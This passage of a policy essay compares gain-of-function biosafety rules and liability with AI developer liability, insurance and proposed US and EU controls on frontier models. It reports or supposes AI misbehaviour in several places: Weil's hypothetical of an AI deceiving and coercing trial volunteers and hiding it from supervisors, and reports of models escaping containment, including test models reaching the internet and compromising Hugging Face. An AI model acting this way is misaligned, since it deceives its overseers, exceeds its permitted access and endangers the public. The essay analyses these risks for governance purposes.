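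The second objection is about lost knowledge. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

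HHS replies that it will keep supporting research into vaccines, treatments and tests. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products. But a vaccine project may depend on earlier work whose use was not obvious at the time, and that work would have to pass the review without the exemption.

The evidence on the benefits of gain-of-function research is mixed. GAO reviewed published literature and interviewed eight experts. It found that the research had added to knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. This weakens the claim that a ban would soon lead to many deaths. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because basic research often contributes to a treatment indirectly and years later.

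Before 2026, the agencies that funded the research also decided which projects deserved extra scrutiny, and GAO had criticised the test they used. A separate review body that can audit their decisions provides the missing independent check, if the government appoints competent people and gives them time to work.

Some scientists also fear that the work will move abroad. American funding conditions can restrict any laboratory that takes American money, whether in Rotterdam or Wisconsin, but not one funded by a foreign or private sponsor. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), GAO found that almost all the large economies it examined had public biosafety guidance similar in some ways to America's, but that the documentation varied widely, even for agents such as the Ebola virus. If a risky experiment moved to a country with weaker supervision, the American ban could make the world slightly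 less safe. Segal nevertheless thought the policy was a step towards making other countries meet American standards.

The select agent programme provides some evidence on how strict rules affect research. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. The numbers of researchers and papers both rose, contrary to what many scientists had feared, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The government had also spent heavily on defence against biological weapons after the anthrax letters, which probably explains much of the growth and perhaps some of the higher cost per paper.

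### Do the controls reduce accidents?

There is little direct evidence that any of these controls makes accidents rarer. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) counted 727 reports of lost or released select agents in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Laboratories reported 11 infections among staff, no deaths and no spread to anyone else. This record is reassuring, but there is no reliable count from before registration for comparison. The number of reports also rose steeply over those years, probably because laboratories became better at reporting.

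Some laboratories do not report at all. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university did not tell the CDC until a campaign group asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's select agent work in 2007, and the university paid $1 million the following year, far more than the fine at Pirbright. The select agent programme's own inspections had not uncovered the infection.

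The anthrax mistake of 2014 happened in a registered federal laboratory with vetted staff. Registration did not prevent it, though it meant officials knew which laboratories held the agent. The programme was designed mainly to stop theft and misuse, and tighter security does not stop a worker from mistaking live bacteria for dead ones.

To measure the effect of the rules, researchers would need the number of accidents per hour of work in both regulated and unregulated laboratories, but nobody collects those figures. GAO has repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, and the government had not created one by December 2025. The new draft from NIH (2026) would help a little by requiring institutions to report every incident in the two highest containment levels, including possible exposures.

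The argument for prohibiting an experiment does not depend on accident statistics, because a laboratory cannot release a virus it never made. Whether a ban lowers the total risk depends on how many experiments stop and how many continue elsewhere with less care.

### Why liability plays so small a part

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the select agent laws and the 2026 policy contain no scheme to compensate people outside the laboratory, so victims of an accident must rely on the ordinary law. If a court ordered a university to pay damages under the False Claims Act, the money would go to the Treasury and the whistleblower, not to anyone who had caught the virus.

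The size of the possible harm partly explains this. Ebright told Britschgi that an accident could kill tens of millions of people and cause tens of trillions of dollars in damage. Even a thousandth of that damage would be more than almost any university could pay.

Governments also wrote most of these rules with weapons in mind. The threat of having to pay damages does not deter a terrorist, so a treaty against chemical warfare and a law passed after the anthrax letters relied on inspections and prison sentences.

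The state funds or runs much of the research, so victims may have to sue the government. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die from the anthrax letters, sued the United States in 2003, arguing that the army had failed to guard its anthrax. In 2008 Florida's highest court ruled that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care that nobody steals and spreads it. The federal government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault. The case took eight years, even though the FBI had traced the spores to an army laboratory.

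These reasons are convincing for an epidemic or a deliberate attack, but they do not explain why the rules leave out smaller accidents that a university could afford to pay for, such as an infected cleaner or a neighbour's lost cattle. Germany and Switzerland require permits and impose strict liability for the same genetic experiments, so a country can use both. The United States could require laboratories that apply for federal money to accept strict liability for outsiders' injuries up to a fixed sum, and to prove that they are insured for that amount. It could do this without changing its list of prohibited experiments.

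## What liability do AI developers face?

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. A developer that took reasonable care would therefore probably owe nothing for a disaster its model caused, much like a British laboratory whose modified organism escaped. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposed strict liability instead, with extra damages to account for catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.

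### How a court would treat an AI disaster

Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and ten patients die. Their families sue the developer.

AI developers owe other people a duty of care even if no legislature passes a law on AI. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) for the research organisation RAND, explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

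The duty of care in negligence seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan thinks a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would have no claim in negligence, even if the developer's carelessness led to the fraud. An attack that closed a port or a bank could cause huge, purely financial losses, so a developer might pay for only a small part of the harm, as the Pirbright laboratories did.

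The families also have to show that the developer was careless. Courts give a lot of weight to what other companies do. If most developers test their models for hacking ability, block dangerous requests and protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft, a developer that does none of this will look negligent. Safety-minded companies can therefore raise the standard for everyone by publishing what they do. If the whole industry neglects a precaution, the families can't use industry practice as evidence of carelessness, although a court can still find the whole industry careless.

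A developer may still be liable for harm caused by a hacker's crime. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. AI companies discuss hacking openly and build safeguards against it, which suggests that they foresee it. But some courts require the crime to have been especially likely, and states have disagreed about similar claims over guns. If an attack hurt people in several states, the developer could be held liable in some of them but not others.

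Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The families must show that the hacker used this model and that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test, they must show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument that this requirement will make it difficult to hold developers liable, because nobody can trace how a model arrives at its output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when carelessness raised the risk of the kind of accident that happened. They relaxed it a great deal for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

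A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and how. If it publishes the weights, a hacker can run the model privately, and victims' families may never learn which model he used. The requirement to prove causation therefore favors developers that choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

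AI developers may also have defences that a virus laboratory could not use. RAND's primer discusses the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability can be stricter than negligence, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The company agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, so no jury decided them.

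Even if a model is a product, the plaintiff usually has to show that its design was defective. Under one common test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent. Some states instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself fails that test. Consumer expectations are less clear for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, since hospitals need that skill to protect themselves.

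Product liability also applies mainly to things that companies sell or distribute. It probably would not cover stolen weights, many free releases, or a model that caused harm while the developer was still using it internally. The last gap is becoming more important because developers use their most powerful models for their own research. Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, has escaped from a company and caused trouble outside it, in the first known case of its kind.

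### Could training be abnormally dangerous?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats both as abnormally dangerous and imposes strict liability for the harm they cause. Lawyers warned the scientists at Asilomar about the same rule. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that strict liability suits AI because its developers admit they do not know what it can do.

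Under the most recent version of the rule, the activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan doubts that releasing a model would qualify. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. Building a model with dangerous abilities will also no longer be uncommon once many companies have one.

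These objections are weaker for training and internal testing. A company that tests its own model is using it, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. It would still be hard to prove that the risk remains highly significant despite reasonable care, because experts disagree widely about its size. A judge in the 1970s would have had the same problem with genetic manipulation.

### The European Union drops its AI liability law

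The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Victims in Europe will instead rely on national negligence law and on a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. A company is strictly liable if its product is defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively hard to prove, the claimant may need to show only that they are likely.

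Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property they use only for work. The families in the hospital example might therefore have a claim, but the hospital would not. The directive also excludes free, open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. In most cases, a company can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. Germany's genetic engineering act, by contrast, makes laboratories pay for harm even when nobody could have discovered the danger.

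### Weil's proposal: pay for the near miss

Weil wants developers to be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. He accepts that this would not be enough, because a company that caused a large enough catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. He therefore proposes to charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of damage to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that would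 give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

Suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets and could have halved the risk of catastrophe by spending $500 million. Society would have gained $1 billion. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would have saved only $50 million, or 0.1 percent of its assets, so it would not have spent the money. Under Weil's rule, it would have saved another $1 billion in punitive damages, provided it was sure that an accident like the drug trial would reveal the risk.

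Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay. In the example, each participant's share of the total is 1 percent, and 1 percent of $2 billion is $20 million.

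EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries. Weil includes these terms because a developer might otherwise prevent small, revealing accidents without reducing the larger danger, a problem he acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

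The $2 billion award is correct only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a 10 percent chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost society $2 billion. The formula can correct for this because CT is the compensation the developer expected beforehand, which in that case is $1 million, but the awards soon become enormous.

| Chance of the near miss | Punitive damages needed in total | For each participant |
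|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 50% | $4 billion | $40 million |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion |

A developer with $50 billion could not pay the award in the last row, so the original problem returns. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if warnings are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation were far above single digits, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to one. A state could pass a law dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

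### Objections to strict liability

Weil was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan has since argued at length against strict liability.

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because a jury does not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's delusions, he would let the jury infer that the developer had been careless.

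Neither change would help a jury estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests basing the estimate on safety tests of the model. For each way the model might cause a disaster, experts would estimate the probability that it could do so, and then the probability that it would. He points out that regulators need similar estimates and have to make them before anything has gone wrong.

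This advantage is smaller than it sounds. By Weil's own account, the jury should use only what a reasonable developer could have known when it deployed the model. Experts may use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but they are not supposed to raise their risk estimates because of it. The dispute over the bird flu experiments is also discouraging, because experts' estimates of the risk differed enormously.

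A second disagreement is about innovation. Weil says that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise work whose benefits spread to other people. Ramakrishnan thinks subsidies are too crude, because a developer makes thousands of small decisions about what its model will do. Suppose a user asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay damages whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often, and a general subsidy will not change that. This argument is convincing for everyday advice, but it matters less for the ability to design a new pathogen, which few people need. Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to such abilities.

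Weil also argues that a developer cannot be found negligent for releasing a model whose dangers nobody knows how to remove, since there is no precaution that it failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because American courts have held that selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use can be negligent, so a jury could decide that a model should not have been released. He found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent.

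Ramakrishnan argues that the bankruptcy problem can make strict liability a weaker deterrent than negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer one in the hope of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

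Weil's punitive damages would restore the difference between the two releases, because a near miss would cost the developer $10 billion after the safer release and $50 billion after the riskier one. His proposal needs these damages because strict liability without them could leave a developer less careful about the worst disasters than negligence does.

Any form of liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger, because a record of known risks can be used against them in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety checks into one week. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. Lawsuits like this expose internal decisions, but they also give companies a reason not to document risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that outside experts or officials need the power to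 check whether developers are investigating the risks properly. Weil would still rely mainly on liability, but he accepts that it cannot deal with every danger, such as one company's release pushing its competitors to take more risks.

### Could the developers pay?

In his study of insurance, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that sum because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company.

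| Developer | Finances in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Worth $80 billion, with Elon Musk's fortune behind it | Probably |
| OpenAI | Worth $300 billion, but losing billions a year | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Worth about $60 billion and not yet profitable | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
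| Mistral and Cohere | Annual revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Probably not |

These figures go out of date quickly, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. A start-up's value also doesn't reliably show how much victims could collect, because much of it comes from software and skilled staff, who can leave if the company is failing.

Most leading developers can therefore pay far more than a university could. But the damage from the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example would exceed the net assets of any company in the table. American losses from Covid-19 are estimated at 16 times that amount.

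Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He blames the race for customers. Competition encourages companies to stop their chatbots from making things up, because that increases sales, but preventing a disaster that may never happen wins few customers. His explanation is plausible, but his test stops at $20 billion, so it tells us little about how companies treat risks of $1 trillion.

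### What insurers cover and exclude

Existing policies probably cover most of the AI accidents that have happened so far, according to insurance brokers. Trout describes three kinds:

- Professional policies for technology companies may pay when a careless developer's AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code.
- General liability policies may pay if AI in a physical product injures someone.
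- A few cyber policies may pay if an AI agent opens a security hole.

Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers and customers may disagree about what they cover. Insurers have started to remove this doubt by excluding AI. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

Catastrophes are largely uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each claim. If an AI-assisted attack cut off a region's electricity, the victims could probably collect very little from the developer's insurers.

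Weil would make developers buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A company that could not find an insurer, or persuade its investors to set aside enough money, would be unable to deploy the model. The requirement would work much like a licence, with an insurer in place of an official. Weil was still proposing this in February 2026, in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Insurers have sold cyber policies for more than 20 years, but they have struggled to work out which precautions reduce losses, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. AI models change even faster, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to study.

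Trout agrees that insurers will not make frontier AI safer by default. He recommends a single specialised insurer, which would have a reason to pay for research into the risks because no competitor could use the results to undercut it. But it would have to set its first premiums with almost no evidence.

### The fight over liability in 2026

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from the claims that Weil wants to strengthen. Cutinello described it in The Daily Line as an initiative of OpenAI. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost over $100 million in computing. The developer of such a model would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer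 could also have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless might therefore have had to pay for $900 million of damage but owed nothing for $1.1 billion. Most of the companies in Trout's table could pay $1 billion, so liability for that much damage still gives them a reason to be careful, but the bill would have removed it.

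OpenAI told CBS News that it supported Illinois's SB 3444 as a step towards consistent safety rules. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a different one, which would have required independent audits. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. In July the governor signed another law, which requires large AI companies to have yearly audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported.

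A House Democrat released draft legislation on 7 October that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). The draft has no legal force, and its sponsor would still have to introduce it as a bill.

State governments have sued without waiting for new laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. A state can afford a long case better than a bereaved family can, which makes it less likely that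 a developer will escape liability because nobody sues. But these suits concern harm to individual users, which OpenAI could probably pay for.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits are using a private lawsuit to seek an injunction on a matter that a government would normally decide. Opponents of genetic manipulation tried something similar in 1977, but the court in *Mack v. Califano* refused because NIH had already examined the risks. The judge in San Francisco will have no comparable federal review of frontier AI, but may be just as reluctant to halt a whole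 field of research.

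## What state controls apply to AI research?

No law in the United States or the European Union makes a company get permission before it trains an AI model. Most of the existing laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, but it had to use export controls to do so. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let officials halt a dangerous model.

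Some rules apply when a company releases a model to customers. Others apply while the company is training the model, testing it or using it internally, and only this second group controls research. A rule on release has no effect on a model that never leaves the company, just as a rule on selling vaccines would not stop a laboratory from making a more contagious virus.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Requiring a licence to sell AI models would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing.

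### The laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
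| Who has the main duties | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties before harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft |
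| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a training run | None | None | None, though the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal |

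SB 53 covers some of a developer's internal use of its models, including models it does not sell. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively for its own work, and the developer must regularly send California a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in that use.

Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework itself. The 1976 NIH guidelines specified the level of containment an experiment needed, but SB 53 sets no such levels. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own promises, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was still a bill, though it preferred federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

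The fines in California are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, and would be €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the original version would not have controlled training. Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, adds yearly outside audits.

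The EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own research may therefore have no obligations to the Commission. But a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 operations, so officials may hear about a training run before it ends. The developer must also assess risks that arise from development.

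### How the United States suspended two models

Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of restrictions under US export control law. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from certain foreign buyers. American rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they can disrupt a domestic service. The Dutch government used similar powers when it made Ron Fouchier apply for a licence to send his bird flu paper abroad.

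Export controls let a government act quickly because it needs no new law. But export law mainly governs who receives a technology, and a model that might escape during its developer's own tests is dangerous whoever the customers are. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company that thinks officials have misjudged its model has little chance to prove it.

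The June suspension is therefore evidence that the American government can quickly cut off access to a commercial model. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a training run, because Anthropic suspended access to models it had already trained.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several powers specific to AI. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The terms below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

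Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the terms of the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban some research outright, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

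| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they could halt | Effect on state law | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The commerce secretary, with court review later | Development, release and internal use | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Keeps generally applicable law; shields licensed safety assessors |
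| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | A model that officials deem unsafe, with details unsettled | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Release | Overrides some laws on catastrophic risks | Creates a duty of care; no rule on private claims reported |
| Anthropic's AEGIS Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | No rule on private claims reported |
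| Sanders and Casar bill | Any "superintelligence", and all advanced AI until safety rules exist | Congress imposes the ban; a new department approves other models | Development and release | No override reported | Up to 20 years in prison; no rule on private claims reported |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use almost the same figures but cover different dangers. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, as well as models that escape control or that carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft reportedly covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. If a model could teach terrorists to make sarin, the government could use the FRONTIER Act against it, but apparently not Anthropic's bill.

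Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would leave out most research. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

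### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would not require a company to ask before training a model. The government would instead collect information and step in if it found an imminent danger. An order could go through these stages:

1. A licensed assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without such a report.
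2. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
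5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

No court could interfere with a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary could therefore stop a company's research for up to 45 days without a judge's approval. The June 2026 suspension lasted less than half that time.

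An order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as a fine-tuned copy with a new name. Unless the order exempted them, it would cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. A company with billions in revenue might be able to afford that, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

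Section 8 of the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export controls for that purpose again. It could probably still use them for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a hostile state, so the limit might depend on how officials explained their decision.

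### Who would check the developers?

The FRONTIER Act places the heaviest duties on companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, to examine its records and judge whether its precautions were good enough.

The bill defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes if its expected benefits are greater than that. Economists would agree that this is the comparison society should care about, but, as in the bird flu dispute, nobody can measure the probability well.

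Unlike insurers, the assessors would not have to pay for their mistakes, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and only if the assessor had broken the rules.

Without this protection, few firms might take the job, since a single judgment could ruin them. An assessor could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. That gives it some reason to be careful, but a firm with one very large customer might worry more about losing that customer. The bill tries to address this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly GAO reports on the assessors' independence.

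### Which texts did the companies write?

Anthropic wrote the AEGIS Act, which would regulate the company itself. OpenAI was behind SB 3444, an Illinois bill on liability shields that did not pass. The FRONTIER Act came from congressional offices, although one sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

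An AI developer can draft a useful bill because its staff know which tests are possible. Anthropic's draft would place real burdens on large developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that they would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and let registered outside evaluators review them.

The clauses on suspending a model are more favourable to developers. Under the draft from Anthropic, which had just been through the June suspension, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

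The drawback of requiring a judge is that judges have no staff of AI experts and would depend on what the department and the company told them, perhaps while a model was already out of control. But courts can issue urgent orders within hours, and a judge has less reason than a politically appointed secretary to punish a company the president dislikes.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September, when it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November.

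Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements would regulate research itself, whether or not the company released the result.

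The rewrite would also change how the bill affects states. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas. One of its definitions includes any requirement to obtain approval before training a model, so the bill would probably have stopped a state from licensing training runs to prevent a catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an outline Trahan published on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive.

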